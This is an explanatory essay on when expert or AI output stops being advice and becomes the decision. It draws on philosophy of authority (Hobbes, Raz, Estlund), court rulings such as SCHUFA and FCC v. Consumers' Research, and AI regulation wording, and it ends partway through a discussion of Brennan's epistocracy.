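# Advising and deciding: who should hold authority when an expert's output becomes the decision

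## What separates advice from a decision

Advice is information or reasons that one party gives to another who remains free to act otherwise. A decision commits a person or an institution, or changes someone's position, without further judgement by anyone else. Courts, hospitals, firms and governments mostly give the two jobs to different people. For example, an expert witness reports to a judge, who then rules, and an analyst rates a bond before an investor decides whether to buy it. In practice the expert's report, rating or score often settles the matter, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce many such outputs. Any argument about who should hold authority in these cases needs a way to tell advice from a decision that doesn't rely on the output itself.

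A surveyor inspects a house for a buyer and values it at £400,000. The buyer may offer less, offer more because she likes the garden, or ignore the report. But if she and the seller have signed a contract to trade at whatever price the surveyor names, the same inspection and valuation set the price, and she owes £400,000 even if she thinks it is £30,000 too high. English courts enforce such contracts. In *Campbell v Edwards*, reported in Estates Gazette, a landlord who wanted to overturn a valuation had no claim against his tenant, and his remedy was against the valuer.

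A surveyor's valuation form is identical whether the valuation is advice or a decision. Which one it is depends on what the buyer and seller agreed before the surveyor arrived.

### Steps from informing to deciding

The surveyor can tell someone a fact, commit her to an act, or do something in between. One intermediate option is a recommendation, which is advice that names one course of action. Another is a decision by default, which is a recommendation that takes effect unless someone intervenes.

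| Step | What happens in the house sale | What the buyer must do to get a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The surveyor reports a value of £400,000 and a failing roof | Nothing yet; she still has to work out an offer |
| Recommendation | He tells her to offer £380,000 | Offer something else, or make no offer |
| Decision by default | Her agent will offer £380,000 on Friday unless she objects | Object before Friday |
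| Decision | Under the contract, his figure is the price | Persuade the seller to release her, or find a ground for going to court |

The large change comes between the second row and the third. If the buyer does nothing, a default submits the offer, while a recommendation does not.

In discussing tacit consent to government, political philosophers have long debated whether silence like hers counts as a person's own act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a board meeting at which the members consent to a date because the chair proposes it, asks for objections and hears none. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands that it does, it is clear how and when to give consent, giving it is not difficult, and the consequences of dissent are not too severe. In a variation by the legal scholar Lea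 Brilmayer, a window washer swings in and makes the same proposal, and the board says nothing. Nobody would call that consent, because the window washer had no standing to ask.

Both points also apply to defaults. A buyer who knew about the Friday deadline and could have stopped the offer with a phone call has arguably decided by keeping quiet. If nobody told her about the deadline, the person who set it made the decision, even if she is the decision-maker on paper.

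The lower steps matter too, though less visibly. *Does the human still make the decision?*, a blog post by benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, uses the example of a friend's birthday. A calendar entry reminds you of the date. A slightly different calendar adds "you should message her". A networking site fills in the greeting and leaves you to press send, and some later product may press send as well. Most people are comfortable with the reminder and have grown used to the prefilled greeting, because the person still makes the final call. benjosaur doubts that this is enough, since the earlier steps determine what the final call is about. The post includes no measurements, but its argument is sound as far as it goes, because someone choosing whether to send a ready-made message has less to decide than someone starting from a blank page.

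### What counsel and command ask of the hearer

In *Leviathan*, his 1651 treatise on the state, Hobbes observed that a commander and a counsellor both say "do this", and that people confuse the two, often in whichever direction suits the conclusion they want. He distinguished them by the reasons they give. Someone who commands expects his own will to be reason enough, while someone who counsels argues from the benefit to the person he is addressing. The hearer therefore has to obey a command, but has to examine the argument for counsel and then choose whether to follow it.

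Hobbes concludes that nobody can be obliged to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it. He also says that nobody can claim a right to be another person's counsellor. In his view, whoever asks for counsel is its author, so a sovereign who asks for an opinion cannot fairly punish the adviser for giving one.

The weak part of Hobbes's distinction is its appeal to benefit. A lifeguard can order swimmers out of the water for their own good, and a salesman on commission can give advice for his own profit. Hobbes partly allowed for the salesman, because he defined counsel as only claiming to serve the hearer, whatever the speaker intends, and he called counsellors who press their advice for their own ends corrupt. His point about obligation has held up better, and it includes an exception that nearly fits the surveyor's contract. If a man covenants to follow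 counsel, "then is the counsel turned into the nature of a command". The fit is not exact because the surveyor has no will of his own about the sale, and the buyer is bound by her promise to the seller.

Many people hand over a decision without promising anything. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, considers a patient who does what the doctor advises. The doctor hasn't given a command and the patient isn't obeying one, yet the patient lets the doctor make the decision. Owens adds that one is often obliged to follow a doctor's advice, which Hobbes had ruled out. Even if Hobbes is right about the obligation, his distinction between command and advice misses something here. It sorts utterances by what the speaker offers as a reason, but it was the patient who turned the advice into a decision, by not weighing it.

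### Being an authority and being in authority

Philosophers distinguish being *an authority* on a subject, which means knowing more about it than others do, from being *in authority*, which means holding a position that carries the right to decide. A patient defers to a doctor as an authority on medicine, while a litigant complies with a judge because the judge is in authority. Richard B. Friedman set out this distinction in a 1973 essay on the concept of authority, which Flathman (1989) cites in *Toward a Liberalism*. According to Flathman, an official in authority may make certain decisions whether or not he is an authority on their subject.

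Groudine (1980), in *Authority*, an essay on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, uses an imaginary Judge Smith to separate advice from a decision. Smith is an authority on constitutional law because he has a systematic knowledge of it, but his power to award damages comes from sitting on the bench. If he confuses the Fifth Amendment with the Fourteenth, his ruling is still authoritative under Hart's theory. When he leaves office, he keeps his knowledge but can no longer award damages. Hart himself used the comparison of scoring in a game. Any spectator can announce that a team has scored, and the one with the best view may well be right, but only the official's announcement has authority.

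The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a theoretical authority, whose judgement gives other people a reason to believe something, from a practical authority, whose directive gives them a reason to do something. The buyer who treats her surveyor as an authority changes her mind about what the house is worth, while the buyer under contract can pay £400,000 and still think it is worth £370,000.

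Most theorists hold that reasons of the second sort are content-independent, meaning that the duty comes from who issued the directive and in what form. The buyer would therefore have owed £390,000 if the surveyor had written that figure instead. Joseph Raz, whose account has been the most influential, adds that a directive excludes some of the reasons on which the hearer would otherwise have acted. A manager's instruction displaces the employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but it may not displace the objection that the task is dangerous, if safety lies outside the manager's authority. Similarly, the surveyor's contract prevents the buyer from refusing to pay because the figure is too high, but not because the seller bribed the surveyor.

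The contracted surveyor fits neither phrase well. He holds no office, and his knowledge alone obliged nobody. Flathman describes another form, authorisation, in which one person permits another to act on his behalf. I may authorise you because I think you are an authority on the matter, or for some other reason. Within the limits I set, you can commit me to things I dislike, and usually my only recourse is to withdraw the authorisation. In the house sale, two people authorised the surveyor together, so neither can withdraw the authorisation alone.

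All of this concerns who has the right to decide. Who decides in fact is a separate question. The economics of organisations distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right. If a buyer always offers exactly what her surveyor recommends, and would have offered something else without him, she has formal authority but he has real authority. The older philosophical term *de facto authority* is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state has it when people generally obey because enough of them believe in its right to rule. Real authority does not require such a belief, so the surveyor may have it even if the buyer is sure that he has no right to decide and that she has been making the decisions herself.

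### Kinds of AI output

An AI system can take the surveyor's place at any of the steps, and its outputs come in several forms.

- A score is a number that places a case on a scale, such as the estimated probability that a borrower will default.
- A classification puts the case into a category, such as "spam" or "high risk".
- A recommendation names one course of action, such as refusing the loan.
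- A draft is a finished piece of work, such as a refusal letter, that takes effect once a person approves it.
- An action is something that an agent, meaning an AI system with the means to carry out tasks itself, does in the world, such as sending the letter.

The same output can be advice or a decision, depending on how it is used. A bank can show an applicant's default score to a loan officer who reads the whole file. It can also connect the score to a program that refuses every applicant above 20 per cent, and then no one judges the individual case. The bank made its decision when it set that threshold, the probability above which an estimate triggers an action.

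Classification can require judgement even when it looks like clerical work, and benjosaur gives a good example from government. Officials who consult the public on a proposed law may receive more replies than they can read, and software can sort the replies by theme. Competent people would differ on which themes matter in a reply, and reducing a reply to those themes loses information. Ministers still make the decision when they choose among policies that look reasonable in the light of the themes, but someone or something else has already narrowed the material they use.

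People seem to treat advising, drafting and acting as different things to delegate. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people in the United States and Britain three chatbot advisers answering everyday dilemmas. Participants then chose which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates. They refused all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices when the role was to be consulted, 27 per cent when it was to draft a message for review and 38 per cent when it was to act for them. The consulting and acting roles involved the same six tasks, so the gap of 26 percentage points between them is a fair comparison. The drafting tasks were different, so the 27 per cent figure is harder to compare with the other two. All the tasks were hypothetical, and what people say they would delegate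 may be a poor predictor of what they delegate once a product offers it.

The same participants often wanted an adviser who disagreed with them, but did not clearly want this from a delegate. When they were only choosing whom to ask, their most frequent choice, at 40 per cent, was the chatbot that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. That preference disappeared when they chose an adviser for the new tasks. Park and colleagues caution that the two parts of the study differed in framing and in what participants could see, so greater autonomy may not be the cause. Still, a person who can ignore advice risks little by consulting an adviser who disagrees.

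When a system produces a score, a classification, a recommendation or a draft, someone can hold the final say, which is the power to accept or refuse the output before it takes effect. This is harder with agents, because an agent's output can be the action itself. When an agent with access to a firm's bank account pays an invoice, the output is the payment, so nobody has a proposal to accept or refuse before the money leaves.

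Whoever gave the agent the account and set its limits did make an earlier decision. They delegated the right to decide within those limits, usually revocably. This works much as authorisation does for Flathman, except that revoking it stops future payments without recovering those already made. The delegation also covers more than the house contract did. Buyer and seller bound themselves to one figure for one house, and they knew what question the surveyor would answer. The person who sets up the agent may be committing the firm to thousands of payments, some of them in circumstances nobody foresaw. The firm can restore the interval by making the agent stop for approval before each payment, which makes its output a draft again.

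## How to tell when advice has become the decision

Suppose the firm makes its agent stop before each payment until a clerk in the finance office presses "approve". If she approves four hundred payments a day without opening an invoice, it seems more accurate to say that the agent decides, even though she has the formal power to refuse.

Lawyers settle such a case with either a formal or a functional test. Under the formal test, advice remains advice as long as someone has the power to refuse it before it takes effect. Under the functional test, the answer depends on how the output works in practice, regardless of who holds that power. The clerk is the decision-maker under the formal test but probably not under the functional one. The European Union's highest court applied a functional test to credit scores in 2023, and the US Supreme Court applied a formal one in two judgments in June 2025.

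### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells businesses information on people's creditworthiness. It scores a person by grouping her with people who have similar characteristics and using their past behaviour to estimate how likely she is, for example, to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

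OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected her complaint, and then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether producing the score was already a decision. The Court of Justice answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

The case turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article applies when three conditions hold together:

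- there is a decision;
- it rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour;
- it has legal effects for the person, or affects her in a similarly significant way.

If all three hold, the decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with her, she has explicitly consented, or legislation authorises it and provides safeguards.

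The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On significant effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' factual finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. It concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 where the score "plays a determining role" in the granting of credit.

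Under this reasoning, a bank cannot defend itself by saying that a loan officer looked at the file and the decision was therefore not "solely" automated. If the score itself is the decision, the only processing that matters is SCHUFA's, and no human takes part in that.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. Scoring would then be a preparatory step that escaped the restrictions in Article 22. People may demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but OQ could not have demanded it from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made one. She could have asked the bank, but banks generally don't have this information.

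This argument about a gap in protection seems weaker than the one about refusals. It shows that applicants need a right to an explanation from the agency, but a legislature could grant that right without calling the score a decision. The United States does something close to this. As Nathan Genicot explains in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies to disclose credit scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how buyers use the scores.

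Genicot welcomes the judgment but points out a difficulty. The same score is a decision if a bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, but only information if the bank weighs it with other evidence. A credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a bank, employer or insurer will use the score. One solution, he suggests, is to treat every credit agency score as a decision.

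He is right that the rule is awkward to apply, but it isn't incoherent. The surveyor's valuation worked the same way, setting the price of the house only if the buyer and seller had agreed that it would. An agency could also require its customers to declare whether they use a cut-off. Calling every score a decision would solve the timing problem, but it would remove the distinction the Court was trying to draw.

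The judgment is also limited because SCHUFA supplies the score, but the bank chooses the threshold below which it refuses applicants. OQ's score was 85.96 per cent, according to Verfassungsblog. Even if SCHUFA explained the whole calculation, she wouldn't know whether the lender required 86 per cent or 95, or why. The Court left open whether a bank's refusal can also be an automated decision. If a bank refuses almost everyone with a low score, there is a good case that both the score and the refusal are automated decisions.

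### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from a European network of digital rights groups, describes two changes. The article would permit automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of prohibiting them with limited exceptions. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi expects that automation would then become the default in hiring, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. EDRi campaigns against the whole package, so its forecast is partisan, but its point about necessity is hard to answer. A bank can nearly always have an employee decide on a loan, so it would struggle to show that automation was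 necessary under the old wording, and the new wording would remove that obstacle.

As EDRi describes them, both changes concern when automated decisions are lawful. Neither would have overturned the finding that a score can be a decision, but they would have made that finding less important.

The member states have since moved away from the proposal. In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the first compromise draft in the Council, where national governments negotiate, no longer contained the change to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it that day in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). Article 22 is not among the GDPR changes listed in accounts of that position by The Brussels Times (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), the Society for Computers & Law (*EU Council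 backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*) and the law firm Lewis Silkin (*Digital Rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament start once Parliament has its own position, so the amendment could in principle return. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies as the Court interpreted it.

### The power to refuse in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*

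American telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises communications services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate by dividing the fund's projected expenses by the companies' projected revenue. The rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2 per cent. The FCC appointed a private non-profit company to administer the fund, and that company prepares the projections. The campaign group Consumers' Research argued that the company was in effect setting the charge, and that the Constitution does not let private bodies govern. Six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the argument in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

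The legal rule came from two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. In 1940 it upheld a replacement under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices to a government agency. The companies were advisers because the agency could approve, reject or change their proposals.

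One FCC rule looks like a decision by default. The FCC has 14 days to change the quarterly rate after publishing it, and then the rate is "deemed approved". Consumers' Research took this to mean that the administrator's projections could gain legal force without formal approval.

The Court replied that the challengers had overlooked the steps before the 14 days begin. The administrator submits its expense projections at least 60 days before the quarter starts and the revenue figures at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews them, revises them if necessary, calculates the rate and publishes it. When the 14 days run out, the FCC loses its last chance to change a figure it has already adopted. This answer is convincing as long as someone at the FCC actually reviews the submissions.

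The challengers also argued that the FCC's review is a rubber stamp because the agency approves the projections almost automatically. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, held that the number of revisions was legally irrelevant. The projections cannot take effect without the agency's approval, and that is enough, "regardless of how freely given". She also gave two possible explanations, besides inattention, for why the FCC changes few projections. Former commissioners told the Court that the administrator shares its figures informally before submitting them, so any disagreement may be resolved before the public sees a number. There may also be little to disagree about, since the FCC's own rules fix who is eligible and how to calculate the subsidies.

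These explanations are a good reason not to infer inattention from a low number of revisions. Kagan's rule goes further, because the officials' signature would satisfy it even if someone proved that they signed without opening the file. The U.S. Supreme Court had other evidence of control in this case: the FCC appoints the administrator's board, approves its budget, forbids the administrator to make policy and hears complaints from anyone the administrator's actions have harmed. A court could have treated those facts as essential and reached the same result under a more demanding test.

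Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against delegating to private bodies. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He objected mainly to the earlier transfer of power from Congress to the FCC. He regards the charge as a tax and believes that Congress must set the rate itself, or perhaps a cap. He argued that even an absurd cap of $5 trillion would help, because voters would know who was responsible for the charge on their phone bills. Congress can repeal the scheme whenever it likes, so it too has a kind of power to refuse, but Gorsuch evidently does not think that this makes the rate Congress's decision.

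### When a statute makes advice binding

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025) concerned advice that Congress had turned into law. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer experts, grades preventive health services such as cancer screening. An A means high certainty of substantial benefit, a B means at least moderate certainty of moderate benefit, and C and D are for services with little or no benefit. The grades were only advisory until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most health insurers to cover services graded A or B at no cost to the patient. More than 40 services have one of those grades.

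The Act also changed the constitutional status of the panel's members. They were not officers of the United States while they only advised, but once their grades bound insurers, both sides in the case agreed that they were officers. Braidwood Management, a health and wellness business that objected to the coverage rules, argued that they were principal officers, whom the President must nominate and the Senate must confirm. The government argued that they were inferior officers, whom the Secretary of Health and Human Services could appoint. Which they were depended on whether the Secretary directs and supervises their work.

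A federal appeals court had sided with Braidwood, relying on a provision that the panel must be "independent" and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. The court could not see how a political appointee could supervise such a panel.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion was based on the Secretary's powers to remove members and to stop their grades from taking effect. A grade binds insurers only after at least a year. During that time the Secretary can ask the panel to reconsider, replace members who refuse, or direct that the grade is not "in effect". He need not review every grade, as long as he has the discretion to do so. Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that some of the statutes the majority relied on give the Secretary no authority over the panel, because it is not part of the Public Health Service.

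In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court majority noted that the department's vaccine committee works under a different regulation. Its recommendations on insurance coverage take effect only when the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts them. If officials do nothing, the committee's recommendation remains advice, but the Task Force's B grade becomes binding, so the Task Force decides by default. The difference did not matter to the Court, since the Secretary could block the Task Force's grades and could also introduce a rule requiring approval for them. It matters more for working out who decided, because an insurer may acquire a duty that no official chose to impose.

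The Secretary's power is also one-sided. The Court accepted that he may be unable to compel the panel to award an A or a B. He can spare insurers from having to cover a service that the panel favours, but he can't use the grades to make them cover one that it rejects unless he appoints different members. This is one reason people fight over who sits on such panels.

If the European judges had used the American test, SCHUFA would have won, because every bank remained free to lend to OQ. The American cases were about who holds public power, and a formal test suits that question because officials can apply it in advance by reading the rules. But OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had assessed her and to contest the result. A formal test would have given her little protection, since a bank can keep the power to reject a score without ever using it.

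### Legal wordings for AI

Legislators and officials who write rules for AI have mostly preferred functional tests, though they have set the bar at different heights.

| Wording | Source | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantial factor" | Colorado's 2024 act on AI | Whether the output assists a decision and could alter its outcome |
| "Materially influencing" | EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Whether the output affects the substance, and so the outcome, of a decision |
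| "Principal basis" | US Office of Management and Budget, memorandum M-25-21 | Whether the decision rests mainly on the output |
| "Meaningful human involvement" | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | What a person contributes to the decision |

Suppose software ranks 200 job applicants, and a manager reads the top 20 applications and picks five people to interview. Colorado's wording easily covers the ranking, because it assists the choice and could alter it. The ranking also materially influences the choice in the EU's sense, because it determines which applications the manager reads.

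"Principal basis" is harder to apply. The ranking is clearly the principal basis for rejecting the 180 applicants whose papers nobody opened. It may not be the principal basis for choosing five of the remaining 20, if the manager read those applications with care. The British wording splits the applicants the same way, but because a person was meaningfully involved in 20 of the cases and absent from the other 180. An employer who calls the whole process "human-reviewed" is therefore accurate about only a tenth of the applicants.

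The wordings also have different legal consequences. The EU's AI Act treats systems in listed areas such as employment and credit as high-risk, but exempts those that pose no significant risk, including by not "materially influencing" decisions. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption, which rules it out for credit scores like SCHUFA's and probably for the ranking software too. The provider assesses whether its system is exempt before selling it, so it faces the problem Genicot identified of having to predict what customers will do with the output.

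EU legislators adopted the AI part of the Omnibus package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new start dates for the duties on high-risk systems.

The American memorandum, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, binds only federal agencies. It gave them a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, a category defined partly by the term "principal basis". Colorado's legislators postponed their act from February to June 2026 and then reopened its text to changes, so the 2024 definition shows one way to draw the line but may not reflect current duties in the state.

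In Britain the new wording has applied since February 2026. It defines when a decision counts as solely automated, and in most cases such decisions are now lawful if the organisation informs the person and allows her to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This conditional permission is close to the one the Commission proposed for the EU. Much more therefore depends on those safeguards, and on who counts as meaningfully involved. The Act requires anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, but it sets no numerical threshold.

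### Following rate and influence

People who want to show that advice has become the decision usually start with the following rate, which is the share of decisions that match the recommendation. The Wiesbaden judges' "almost all cases" was roughly a following rate for low scores, and Consumers' Research was making a claim about the FCC's following rate. A high following rate proves little on its own, because people might have made the same decisions without the advice. A bank that knows an applicant's income and debts might refuse many low scorers even without SCHUFA's score.

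Suppose two benefits offices use the same software to recommend granting or refusing each claim, and both follow it in 97 cases out of 100. If each had decided its 100 claims without seeing the recommendations, the first office would have agreed with the software in 95 cases and the second in 70.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the recommendation | 97 | 97 |
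| Decisions that would have matched it blind | 95 | 70 |
| Decisions that the advice changed | about 2 | about 27 |

The last row shows influence, the share of cases in which the decision would have been different without the recommendation. The software has more than ten times as much influence in the second office, even though both offices follow its recommendations at the same rate.

The figures are approximate because advice can also push people away. An official who would have granted a claim might refuse it because she distrusts the software that recommended granting it. Her refusal would be an override, a decision that departs from the recommendation. Subtracting 95 from 97 gives only the net change, so the advice could have changed more decisions than that. With two possible outcomes, the advice can have changed a decision only if the office overrode the software or would have disagreed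 with it blind, so the number changed cannot exceed the sum of overrides and blind disagreements. The first office has 3 overrides and 5 blind disagreements, so the advice changed between 2 and 8 of its decisions. For the second office the range is 27 to 33.

Managers can estimate what an office would have decided without the software's recommendations by collecting blind decisions on a random sample of claims. One method is to have officials record a decision on each sampled claim before they see the recommendation, and a final decision afterwards. This shows exactly which decisions changed, and claimants still get any benefit the software brings. But officials may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have written down, so the method may understate how much advice influences decisions in ordinary work.

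The alternative is to hide the recommendation completely for some randomly chosen claims, show it for others, and compare how often decisions match the recommendation in each group. Nobody has to revise an earlier answer, but the comparison measures only the net change, and some claimants get a decision made without the software.

Small samples are enough to detect large effects. With 100 claims in each group, the estimate of 27 for the second office has a margin of error of about 10 either way, so the software is clearly influencing its decisions. The estimate of 2 for the first office has a margin of about 5, so the true figure could be zero. Reducing that margin to 2 would take about 740 claims in each group. The sample must also be random, because if managers choose straightforward claims, both offices will agree with the software nearly every time and look independent of it.

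Blind decisions can also understate a tool's influence when staff have used it for years. Staff may have learned its patterns, and will then reproduce its recommendations without seeing them. The test would show little influence, although the software had changed how the whole office thinks. Collecting blind decisions before the software arrives avoids this, but few organisations think to do it in time.

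The 27 changed decisions in the second office mean that the software, and whoever designed it, controls the outcome of about a quarter of the claims. The office would find it hard to argue that the output does not materially influence its decisions. That influence is not necessarily harmful, since all 27 changes may have corrected mistakes. Whether people decide better with AI advice is a separate question for experiments.

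The first office's low figure doesn't show that its staff are exercising judgement. When the recommendation is hidden, they have to open the file to reach an answer. On an ordinary day they may press "approve" without reading anything, and the results would look much the same as long as the software was usually right. The finance clerk could also be approving invoices without reading them. Her firm can find out by adding a few invoices with obvious faults to her queue, with the payments disabled, and counting how many she refuses.

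## Whether knowing more gives a right to decide

Suppose that all 27 decisions the software changed in the second benefits office were corrections of mistakes. The manager might reasonably ask why the officials should keep the final say. Plato argued along similar lines that the wise should govern, and philosophers now call rule by the knowledgeable *epistocracy*. The argument has three premises:

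1. Some questions have better and worse answers.
2. Some people or systems know the better answers, or get closer to them than others do.
3. Those who know better should decide.

Benefits claims satisfy premise 1, since the rules determine who is eligible. Whether politics satisfies it is more controversial, because someone might say that no law is better than another and that democracy is valuable only because it is fair. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) replies that tossing a coin between two bills would be just as fair, since everyone would equally have no influence on the result. A coin toss would also save the cost of elections, yet hardly anyone would accept it, which suggests that people expect voters to choose better than a coin would.

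*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), a preprint about government by very capable AI, cites two of the well-known critics of premise 2. Robert Dahl argued that no identifiable group has ever shown the competence that rule by guardians would require. Hélène Landemore argues that a varied group of people deliberating together does better than individual experts. Both write about governing whole societies, and neither gives a customer reason to doubt that her pharmacist knows more than she does about drug interactions. If Landemore is right, premise 2 is still true, but it is a group that knows better.

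The medical ethicist Robert Veatch found a different fault, which he named in a 1973 article, *Generalization of Expertise*. People assume that someone skilled in a technical matter is also skilled at making the value choice attached to it. A cardiologist may know that a drug will cut a patient's risk of a heart attack from 10 per cent to 7 per cent and will probably make the patient tired. Whether the lower risk is worth the tiredness is a value choice. Premise 2 is therefore true of the cardiologist's estimate, but the cardiologist may know no more than the patient about the choice. Some people may well have better judgement about values than others, but a medical degree is poor evidence of it.

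### What makes an expert the boss

Estlund accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. He calls the step from knowing better to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". His reply to those who take it is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He says a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's expertise. Governments can't justify their authority this way, because most citizens have never consented to be governed.

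Someone could close the gap between knowing more and having a right to decide by adding a principle that ties expertise to power. To show why this is difficult, Estlund asks his readers to suppose that one religion is true. Its believers then know something important about how people should live, and if those who know should rule, they should rule over everyone who mistakenly doubts them. Most people reject that conclusion even for the religion they believe in. Estlund explains this by arguing that political power needs a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, many of which are mistaken. This requirement is much weaker than unanimous consent, because objections from disqualified views, such as the view that one's own race should rule the others, do not count.

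The economist Bryan Caplan argued that economists understand policy better than most voters do. Estlund answered in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) that reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates know best, and that this possibility alone prevents such experts' knowledge from justifying their power. Caplan responded in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that a test of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

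Caplan has a point, because reasonable people also disagree about majority rule, and Estlund deliberately leaves the list of disqualified views unfinished. Estlund's best answer would be that a voter who loses today may win next time, while unequal voting puts some people permanently under the rule of others. That difference is real, although democracies have permanent minorities too.

Accuracy still matters. Estlund compares democracy with trial by jury. A verdict binds the jailer even if the jury got it wrong, but only because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation tend to produce correct verdicts. A verdict reached by tossing a coin would bind no one. Similarly, he thinks, a democracy has to do better than chance and be the most accurate of the generally acceptable procedures. There may be a more accurate procedure that is not generally acceptable.

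### Why an expert's directive can bind

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate for you if following its directives makes you conform better to reasons you would have "regardless of the command", as *The Service Conception* puts it.

Suppose you have picked 100 mushrooms and want to avoid the poisonous ones. Working alone, you would sort 70 of them correctly, while a mycologist would sort 90. Your mistakes are independent of hers.

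| How you settle disagreements with the mycologist | Mushrooms sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Trust yourself every time | 70 |
| Toss a coin | 80 |
| Follow her every time | 90 |
| Follow her except on 4 mushrooms where you can see that she is wrong | 94 |

You and the expert will disagree about 34 mushrooms, and she will be right about 27 of them. You gain from her knowledge only if you follow her judgment instead of your own when the two conflict. This is why, on Raz's account, a directive can be binding.

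The last row of the table is a problem for the strict version of this view. Travis Quigley argues that citizens would do better with an automatic habit of obeying the state, which they can drop when necessary, than by excluding their own reasons altogether. The same seems true of deferring to the mycologist. If you see her pick up the wrong basket, you would be foolish to eat what she hands you. But the exception helps only if you can recognise her mistakes, and someone who thinks he has found 20 of them is probably mistaken himself.

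On its own, the normal justification thesis seems to support too many claims to authority. Parents might choose a better husband for their daughter than she would, but they have no right to choose him. Raz therefore adds the condition that, in the matter at hand, acting on the right reasons must be more important than deciding for oneself. This gives the intuitively correct result for marriage, but it helps less in disputed cases, because people who disagree about whether an expert should decide will usually disagree about whether the condition is met.

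The authority must also be recognisable. According to Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Raz holds that people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs that it is legitimate. She thinks this requirement causes trouble for his theory, but it brings him closer to Estlund. Under it, the followers of the true religion would have no authority over unbelievers who could not tell that it was true.

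### Brennan's case against ignorant voters

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy. In a reply to Estlund, quoted in Caplan's blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he agrees that it would be a fallacy to treat expertise as a sufficient reason for holding power over others. His own principle, the anti-authority tenet, is that ignorance or irrationality about politics can be a reason to deny someone that power. In his book *The Ethics of Voting*, he asked badly informed voters to abstain, but in the article Caplan discusses, he argues that they should not be allowed to vote.

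Brennan also compares voters to jurors. It would be unjust to enforce a murder conviction if the jurors had ignored the evidence. Like a jury, an electorate imposes its choices by force on people who may not share them, so Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right to competent voters.

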